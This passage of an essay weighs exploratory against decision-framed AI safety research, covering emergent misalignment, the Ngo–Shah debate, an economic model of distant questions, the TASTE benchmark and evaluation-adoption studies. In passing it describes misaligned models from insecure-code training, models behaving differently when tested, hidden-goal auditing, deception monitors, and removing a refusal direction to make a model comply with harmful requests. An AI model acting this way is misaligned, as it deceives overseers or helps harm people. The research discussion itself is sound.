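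A single success is weak evidence about how often undirected work is useful, since researchers seldom write up the odd questions that led nowhere. But the same group has made at least one more accidental discovery. While investigating some strange results, it trained models to answer with bird names that people used only in the nineteenth century. Some of the models then acted as if it were the nineteenth century, naming the electric telegraph as a recent invention and expressing the period's views about women. Two such discoveries in one group suggest that studying small changes to a model's training is a good way to find surprising behavior.

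### Ngo's objection to theories of change

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, has argued that planning around a theory of change can prevent the most important discoveries. In a comment on Google DeepMind's post about its research process, Ngo objected to choosing projects by their expected impact, the team's comparative advantage, and whether they would succeed within ten years. Ngo wrote that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity and wanting to uncover deep truths. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had worked out their theories. If they had considered only plans likely to work within a decade, they might have worked on something else.

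Stanford researcher Christopher Potts gives more examples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). People considered number theory irrelevant until modern encryption depended on it, and many AI researchers dismissed neural networks as a dead end.

Such lists include only the fields that turned out to matter. To estimate the chance that an apparently useless field will become important, one would also have to count the fields that never did. Potts does not treat the list as proof that interpretability will help with safety, and wrote in August 2025 that there was still no success story.

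In later comments, Ngo distinguished three kinds of work: work that mainly persuades politicians and company leaders, engineering that makes models more aligned, and science that might explain something fundamental about intelligence. Ngo wanted more of the science. A project to stop models acting differently when tested could help engineers fix a model, but it could also drift into producing evidence to convince people in charge. Framing a question around a decision-maker carries a similar risk, because a researcher who always asks what would change someone's mind may start to look for whatever is most persuasive.

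Rohin Shah, whom the Google DeepMind team thanks for many of its ideas, replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental, so people who think incremental work can succeed should lean toward it. He also wished Ngo would acknowledge that many people expect such work to reduce the risk substantially. When Ngo recast the contrast as one between engineering and science, Shah pointed out that "engineering" in this sense includes much of what academics call science.

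Shah and Ngo could both be right, since most progress can come in small steps while a few discoveries account for much of the value. Suppose every project designed around a decision produces 4 units of value, while each exploratory project has a 1 percent chance of producing 500 units and otherwise produces nothing. Exploratory projects are then better on average, at 5 units each, but a team that ran 20 of them would have an 82 percent chance of finding nothing. So neither a few disappointing years nor one famous discovery is enough to show whether exploration is worthwhile.

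Google DeepMind accepts that undirected basic science may produce more of the largest breakthroughs, and reports that its team disagrees about how much of it to do. It wants part of the field to work this way, but expects researchers to do too much undirected work without encouragement, because many of them enjoy it most. The advice depends on what other researchers are doing, which the team admits it finds hard to judge.

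Another commenter argued that curiosity had helped create the dangers that safety researchers now worry about, because it was the main force behind AI progress until commercial incentives took over in recent years. The commenter would hesitate to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, because they can overlook problems that are hard to see and make things worse. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, and that the field put this aside when it began to chase measurable scores. Ngo admitted that it is easy to make such an explanation fit after the fact.

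Publishing how to make a model malicious could help someone who wants to do so, so this warning applies to emergent misalignment too. But developers were already using training methods that carried this danger, and they could not have guarded against it without knowing about it. The argument for openness would be weaker for a discovery that mainly made models more capable.

### Do measured tasks crowd out understanding?

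In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), the blogger yogesh makes a different complaint about Google DeepMind's process. Interpretability research can be judged by whether researchers learned something real about how a model works, or by whether a method improved a chosen number, such as how often a monitor catches deception. yogesh argues that a team that tries to use both standards will end up using only the second, because a higher number is easier to show. Methods that look inside models also take a lot of resources, and they are judged against simple methods that don't look inside. Teams then continue only the work that beat the simple methods, even if other work would have taught them more.

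Google DeepMind's written process is broader than this criticism implies. A project can aim at understanding, and its task can be to test a prediction that could turn out false. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses a request, then removing that direction should make it comply with harmful requests. If it does, that supports a claim about how the model works. The team also recommends tasks like Marks's auditing game, in which a model has a hidden goal.

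The process also does not require every project to beat a simpler method. When a project's main result is an explanation, the team considers testing that explanation more important than comparing the project with simpler methods. While using sparse autoencoders to study why models make up facts, one group found features that seemed to be active only for people or things the model knew about. Strengthening or weakening these features changed whether the model answered a question or wrote that it didn't know. The group devised this test only after finding the features.

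Still, the criticism is partly right. Google DeepMind thinks that most of the value for safety comes from showing which methods work, and that comparing them with simpler methods is crucial for this. It valued the study of made-up facts more as evidence that sparse autoencoders can discover things than for what it revealed about the facts. It also wants to judge attempts at complete reverse-engineering by their results on tasks. Under the team's process, a slow project that had improved understanding but not yet predicted any behavior would probably be dropped. The team's choice to do less research on sparse autoencoders shows how this could happen, because the main test measured detection, while the method's strength appears to be discovery.

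The essay's own example supports testing explanations more than abandoning tasks. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which train a model to describe activations in words. Anthropic warned that a description can include things the activations do not contain, and that nobody can tell which part of the activations led to it. According to yogesh, the method may therefore fail on both scoreboards. But a task could expose a fluent, invented description that could otherwise easily pass for understanding. If a description includes a suspicion of being tested, researchers can suppress that suspicion in the model and see whether its behavior changes.

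The essay concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to changing a metric. The discovery of emergent misalignment does not fit this choice well. The evidence was that 20 percent of answers were misaligned, but the researchers had not been trying to raise or lower that percentage. They used it to check that the strange behavior was real, then changed the training data to understand why it happened.

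### Carnehl and Schneider's model of distant questions

Economists have modeled how useful an answer can be beyond the choice that prompted it. In *A Quest for Knowledge*, Carnehl and Schneider (2021) measure a discovery's value by how much it improves decisions, including decisions about related questions that nobody has answered yet.

Suppose the researcher studying the training stage knows only how well it works on one kind of coding task. The nearest useful question is whether it works in another programming language, and a more distant one is whether it works on contracts. Good results on both code and contracts would also give the head of releases some evidence about tasks in between, such as writing technical manuals.

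In the model, all questions lie on a line, and nearby questions tend to have similar answers. Some answers are known, and uncertainty about the others grows with distance from the known ones. Society can act on its best guess or take a safe default option worth 0. Acting on a guess is worth 1 minus the uncertainty, with distance scaled so that the two options are equally good when the uncertainty is 1.

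Now suppose somebody answers a new question at a distance d beyond everything known. For a question between the new answer and the old one, at a distance s from the old one, the uncertainty is

s · (d − s) / d

It is zero at both ends and highest in the middle, where it is d/4. As long as d is no more than 4, acting on a guess is never worse than the default anywhere in the gap. Adding up the value of acting across the gap gives the value of the discovery:

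V(d) = d − d²/6

The first term grows because a more distant answer helps with more questions. The second is the value lost by knowing less about each of them. The value is highest at d = 3. When d is above 4, society goes back to the default for the questions in the middle, so the formula needs an additional term.

| Distance of the new question | Highest uncertainty in the gap | Value of the answer |
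|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.15 |

An answer at distance 3 is worth almost twice as much as one at distance 1, though someone facing a decision about the nearer question might prefer the nearer answer. At much greater distances the value falls, because the answer is too far away to help with most of the questions in between.

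Distant questions are also harder, because in the model the effort needed for a given chance of success is proportional to the uncertainty about the answer. Researchers who care only about the immediate benefit therefore stop short of distance 3 when they move into new territory. Carnehl and Schneider conclude that such researchers choose overly narrow questions and fail too often.

A funder can sometimes do better by paying for a "moonshot", a question so far from existing knowledge that its answer has less immediate value. Suppose the moonshot is at distance 6, where an answer is worth only 1.15. Answering it makes the question at distance 3 easier, because that question then lies between two known answers and its uncertainty falls from 3 to 1.5. The next researcher can have the same chance of success at half the cost, and a success is worth 1.85 instead of 1.50.

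If research cost nothing and always succeeded, two steps of 3 would be better than a jump to 6 followed by filling in the middle, because they would lead to the same knowledge and be worth more in the meantime. The jump can be worthwhile only because it makes later work easier. Carnehl and Schneider find that moonshots are worth funding when research is neither very cheap nor very expensive and society is patient enough to wait for the later discoveries.

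The model supports part of Ngo's objection. A researcher who considers only one decision-maker's next choice will undervalue an answer that helps with many other choices, and may never ask the question that would make later questions easier. But the model assumes researchers know how far each question is from existing knowledge, and that every question matters equally. It gives no reason to think a project is valuable simply because it is unusual.

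This model of a question's value also leaves out surprise, because it treats the value of an answer as independent of what the answer turns out to be. Emergent misalignment was a valuable finding largely because it contradicted what researchers had assumed about training. If the language model trained on insecure code had answered harmless questions politely, as people expected, the result would have attracted little attention.

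### How long to leave the decision unnamed

A researcher can reasonably begin without a decision in mind when looking takes little time or money, strange behavior in that setting would matter to somebody, and nobody can list the likely results. Truthful AI's experiment met all three conditions. But if the head of releases needs an answer by June 20, a researcher whose question could inform that launch should name the decision from the start, because weeks of open exploration could leave too little time for a useful study.

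Judging the setting is difficult. Google DeepMind warns against exploring models deliberately trained to have some flaw, since their quirks may not appear elsewhere, and holds such projects to a higher standard. The model trained on insecure code was of this kind, so researchers who followed the warning strictly might have missed the discovery. But the concern behind the warning was sound, because the discovery's importance for developers became much clearer when Anthropic found the effect in realistic training.

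Google DeepMind's two-week check is a sensible default for most exploratory projects. At two weeks, the researcher needs a testable result, but not yet a decision. The misaligned answers would have passed such a check easily, because anyone could ask the model the same questions and count the results.

Some good projects begin without a decision that their answer could change. One project supervised by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and spent a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers then found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the assistant's character, which raised the practical question of whether strengthening that direction makes a model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team can reasonably explore for longer because it is among the first to examine the internals of new models and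 is unusually good at recognizing promising leads, a combination few researchers have.

The time to name a decision is after the surprising result has survived its first controls, when the researchers are choosing a larger follow-up. By then, people can say which answers are plausible and who might act on them. A well-known result attracts many researchers with the same ideas, as Google DeepMind notes about emergent misalignment, so a follow-up with no particular user is more likely to repeat someone else's work. If the researchers don't know who would use the answer, they can publish their controls and ask developers what would make them train models differently.

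Theoretical work may need years, and a two-week check would stop most of it. Carnehl and Schneider's model suggests judging such projects instead by whether they have made neighboring questions easier to answer. A theorist could check once a year whether other people can now prove, measure or rule out something they could not before. If so, the work may deserve more time even though nobody has yet used it to make a decision.

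## What is known about whether the framing works

Naming the decision-maker, the options and the default before a project starts should make its result more likely to change a decision, but the cases can't confirm this. Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders with a decision in mind, while emergent misalignment was discovered without one. One success of each kind doesn't show which approach produces more successes.

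### What a fair test would need

A fair test would compare similar projects with and without the framing, count the decisions each group changed, and estimate what the decision-makers would have done anyway. A research fellowship could run this test by picking half of its fellows at random to fill in the extended template and talk to the decision-maker they name. The other half would spend the same time on an ordinary research plan, so that extra planning alone couldn't explain a difference. If fellows chose their own group, the ones who already knew people at AI developers might prefer the template, and their contacts could account for any success.

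Counting the changed decisions is harder. The fellowship knows whom to ask about a framed project, but the result of an unframed one could have influenced anybody. It would therefore have to ask the same developers, funders and researchers about every project, without saying whether it was framed. It would also have to wait long enough before asking, because a developer took about nine months to follow up on emergent misalignment, and a survey after three months would have missed that.

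If 10 percent of unframed projects and 20 percent of framed ones change a decision, the test would need about 200 projects in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The MATS cohorts with graded research plans had 72 to 98 fellows, and even the largest would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. Counting changed decisions would also ignore how important those decisions were. If one exploratory project in a hundred makes a very large discovery, a group of 200 has a 13 percent chance of containing no such project, which would make the framing look better than it is.

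None of the alignment projects described above was part of such a test. MATS's comparison of plan grades with mentors' ratings meets some of the requirements for one, since it covered whole cohorts and not only the successes. But it had no group without a plan, and it didn't measure decisions.

A funder of health research could test one part of the framing, the value-of-information estimate, more cheaply. Its panel would rank the proposals twice, and half of the panel would see the estimates before the second ranking. The other half would not, because some rankings would change on a second look anyway. The funder could then compare the two halves to work out how many grants would go to different proposals because of the estimates.

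### Why successful cases mislead

Suppose 100 projects use the framing and 100 don't, and ten in each group change a decision. Researchers who named a decision-maker in advance know whom to ask afterwards, so eight of the ten successful framed projects get written up. Researchers who named nobody often never hear that their result was used, so only two of their ten successes get written up. Readers see four times as many successes from framed projects, although the framing didn't change how many projects succeeded.

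Failures are harder to find than successes, because few people publish accounts of careful studies that decision-makers ignored. Some successes are hidden too, such as when forecasters can't say which companies they advised.

Decisions also tend to have several causes. Google DeepMind's team had seen negative findings from other groups as well as its own, and it might have made the same choice a few months later without running its experiment. Someone counting published cases would probably credit the whole decision to the study that described it best.

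### Judging a project before it starts

Researchers would need a template less if they could recognize valuable projects without one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether AI models can recognize such projects and measures how much experienced people agree about them.

Baig and colleagues had a model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 135 proposals for AI safety research in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after the discussion. They also limited how often a proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

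| Who chose between the proposals | Agreement with the label |
|---|---|
| Researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the labeler | 77% (estimate) |
| Best model, Claude Fable 5 | 60% |
| Weakest models | About 41% |
| Guessing | 50% |

With 92 pairs, guessing would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so even the best model did only slightly better than guessing. Every other model that Baig and colleagues tested, including the newer Opus 5, scored within that range. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models, and two scored near chance and one below it.

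The 77 percent agreement among humans depends heavily on the filtering. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53 percent of the time. Discussion helped only when the labeler was strongly confident, and agreement in those cases reached 68 percent. Keeping only pairs with large differences in score raised it further. The 77 percent describes cases in which somebody saw a clear winner. It may understate agreement even on those pairs, because most had to be checked by combining scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full, agreement was 83 percent, according to *TASTE*'s announcement on LessWrong.

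The labels record what a few people preferred after a short look. Six of the ten researchers supplied all of them, and one supplied 38 of the 92. Each had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. One commenter thought this was too little for a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the projects, so the labels can't show which would have produced true results or whether anyone would have used them.

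They also leave out much of what makes a question decision-relevant. Each proposal answered a question about a practical worry, for instance that a company's defenses against malicious instructions do well in tests but fail against new attacks. Baig and colleagues considered all the answers good enough, so they told the researchers to judge the ideas and ignore how well each one fit the question, although the person with the worry would care a great deal about the fit. Models had the same instructions but took the fit into account anyway, which seems to have lowered their scores. On the 18 pairs that answered the same question, hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs. A low score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model can't tell whether a study would help a particular decision-maker, and the researchers' higher score is equally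 weak evidence that they can.

Experienced people can also be wrong about which ideas will work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) judged methods by their measured effect on ten failures, such as deception and flattery. They gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods, and the best methods from AI agents did better than the researchers' methods. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't help. The problems all had a ready-made score, so the result is not evidence about who chooses better problems.

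*TastyBench*, an earlier project on the same subject, separates choosing a research problem from choosing how to approach it. AI models seem to be better at the second. When *TasteVal* (2026) set the research problem in advance and tested only the design of experiments, the best model beat the human experts. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

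*IdeaTaste* (2026) reports contrary evidence. AI agents read a field's papers up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with the field's 2026 papers. The agents were fairly good at predicting which directions people would pursue, but worse at turning those directions into specific approaches. However, predicting where a field will go is different from choosing a question well, as the early work on sparse autoencoders showed.

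For a single project, the reasons the researchers disagreed in TASTE are more useful than the scores. In 17 percent of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one didn't know about earlier work. Half an hour of discussion with a colleague can fix both. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about what an experiment would find, which a small trial may settle. And 21 percent came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. Having a decision-maker in mind helps with these weights, because a release manager with a June deadline doesn't need the research to be novel.

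### Whether anyone acts on a finding

The company micro1, which recruits people for remote work, uses an AI agent to conduct live job interviews. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) examines how the company evaluated the agent between March and August 2026. Reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one every two weeks, on nine aspects such as delays and interruptions. During that period, the company changed the version used with candidates only three times, on April 12, July 16 and July 29.

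Serious failures, mostly audio and video going out of sync, rose from 2.8 percent of interviews in late March to a peak of 6.3 percent around May 9. The rise showed in the reviewers' scores, but the next change to the live agent came more than two months after the peak. By then the rate was already falling, with no explanation in the company's change log. Some of the failures may have come from a fault in the recordings.

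None of the 27 groups of code changes in the log cites a finding from the evaluations. The changes also did not cluster around the dates when reviewers signed off their scores, with 63 percent coming within seven days of a sign-off, compared with 67 percent expected by chance. Engineers may still have used the findings. When Zhang and Esposito simulated a company in which every change followed a finding within about three weeks, the same timing test detected the connection in only 37 percent of runs.

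One episode looks like a success. On a test version of the agent, reviewers' average impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 in mid-May to 2.9 in the week of June 29. On June 23 the engineers undid one of their changes, and the problem never reached candidates. But nobody recorded whether the engineers had acted on the reviewers' scores or on their own testing, though a one-line note in the log would have been enough.

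Zhang and Esposito also prove that an evaluation has no value if its results can't change what gets repaired, which applies the zero-value result from decision analysis to a running product. Their example shows how the value depends on the capacity to act. An agent has two suspected faults, exactly one of which is real, and each is equally likely to be the real one. Leaving the real fault unrepaired causes a loss of 10 units, and making a repair causes a loss of 1 unit.

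| Repairs the engineers can make | Average gain without the finding | Gain with the finding | Value of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Two | 8 | 9 | 1 |

A finding helps engineers most when they have time for only one repair and don't know which to make. If they have time for two, they can repair both suspected faults, and the finding saves them only the unnecessary repair. A researcher who asks a team leader which decision is coming up should therefore also ask how many changes the team can make before the deadline.

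Findings lose value as they age. The agent's performance shifted even when the company had not changed the live version, perhaps because the supplier of the underlying model updated it or because different people applied for jobs. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks, the uncertainty from such shifts was as large as the biggest improvement they saw around any of the three changes. The estimate is rough, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks. More than 13 weeks passed between the April change and the next one, so by July an evaluation from April may no longer have reflected how the agent performed.

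Evidence from governments gives a better idea of how often people act on findings. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomized trials that 30 US cities had run with a "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to official letters and messages. Adopting a better message was usually cheap, but the cities did so in only 27 percent of cases.

The strength of a trial's evidence did little to predict whether the city used the results. The best predictor was whether the trial had changed a message the city already sent. Cities adopted the new version in 67 percent of those cases, compared with 12 percent when the trial had introduced a new kind of message. Somebody has to approve an existing letter's wording anyway before it goes out again next year, but a new letter requires somebody to start a process for sending it. The cities didn't choose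 at random which trials would use existing letters, so other differences may explain part of the gap. The gap still suggests tying an alignment project to a choice that comes up regularly, such as which tests a developer runs before each release.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they saw them. In another, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, choosing the mayors at random so that they could estimate what would have happened anyway. The informed mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters than the others.

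For every ten mayors who heard about the research, roughly one municipality did something it would not otherwise have done. This is direct evidence that a research finding can change a government's choice. The letters were simple and within a mayor's power to introduce, which probably helped. A finding that calls for an expensive new law might do much worse. The experiment also doesn't test the framing of the original research, because it compared mayors who received the information with mayors who received none. Testing the framing would require a comparison with mayors who received the same information from a project planned differently.

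SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how quickly a developer can respond when an outside tester gives its findings to the people building the model. SecureBio got access on October 26, 2026, to test the risk that people would misuse the model for biological harm, and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them, and released the model on November 17.

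OpenAI had 18 days to respond to SecureBio's early report but only four to respond to the final one, on November 13, so the testers' main contribution to this release came from an unfinished study. It is less clear whether that contribution made customers safer, because every version with the full safeguards had refused the requests throughout. OpenAI might also have strengthened the refusals without being told, but its earlier plan is not public.

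### Judging one's own project afterwards

A researcher can't run a randomized trial on a single project, but can keep the record that micro1 lacked. It takes perhaps an hour in total:

1. Before the study, write down the default option, the date of the choice, and the decision-maker's own estimate of how likely they are to take the default.
2. Forecast the result, and the chance that it will change the choice. Give a copy to someone outside the project.
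3. Just before delivering the result, ask the decision-maker whether the plan has changed.
4. After the choice, ask what they chose and why, without mentioning the study. Only then ask what they would have done without it, and compare the answer with the first note.
5. Ask again after six months or a year, and find out whether anyone else used the result.

The third step is easy to skip. Suppose the head of releases planned in May to ship the model without the extra training stage, but decided in early June to add it because a large customer complained about deception. If the study then finds that the stage works, comparing the final decision with the note from May would wrongly credit the study with a change made because of the customer's complaint.

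In the fourth step, the order of the questions matters because people like to be polite about work they encouraged. A decision-maker who brings up the study unprompted and can say which result mattered gives better evidence than one who agrees that it was helpful. The evidence is better still if a colleague of the researcher asks the questions.

A project can be worth doing even if it leaves the decision unchanged. In the earlier calculation, the study of the training stage was worth 6 units before its cost, but it had only a 44 percent chance of a result that would make the head add the stage. The other 56 percent of the time, the plan would have stayed the same. If instead the result justified a change and nothing happened, that suggests that the researcher misjudged the decision-maker, the deadline or the team's capacity.

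It takes several projects to tell whether the forecasts are accurate. If a researcher gives each project a 40 percent chance of changing a decision, three in a row will change nothing about 22 percent of the time, so that result is no reason for concern. Ten in a row would change nothing less than 1 percent of the time, so after ten such projects the researcher should conclude that the forecasts were too optimistic and look for what the projects have in common.

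When a decision changes after a study, nobody can say precisely how much the study contributed. Zhang and Esposito suggest asking how much of the benefit the study must have caused to cover its cost. At micro1, reviewers were paid a total of $7,806 a month. In September, candidates filed about 428 fewer complaints about interviews than expected from the spring's pattern. If each complaint costs the company $100 to handle, the program paid for itself that month if it caused at least 18 percent of the reduction. People who know the product can usefully debate whether it did, though the reduction was much smaller in the summer months.

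The same calculation applies to the training stage. After a positive result, adding the stage was worth about 13.6 units more than shipping without it, and the study cost 4 units. The study covers its cost if at least 29 percent of that gain can be credited to it. A team that makes this calculation for all its projects should include the cost of the studies that changed nothing, since it could not have known in advance which ones those would be.
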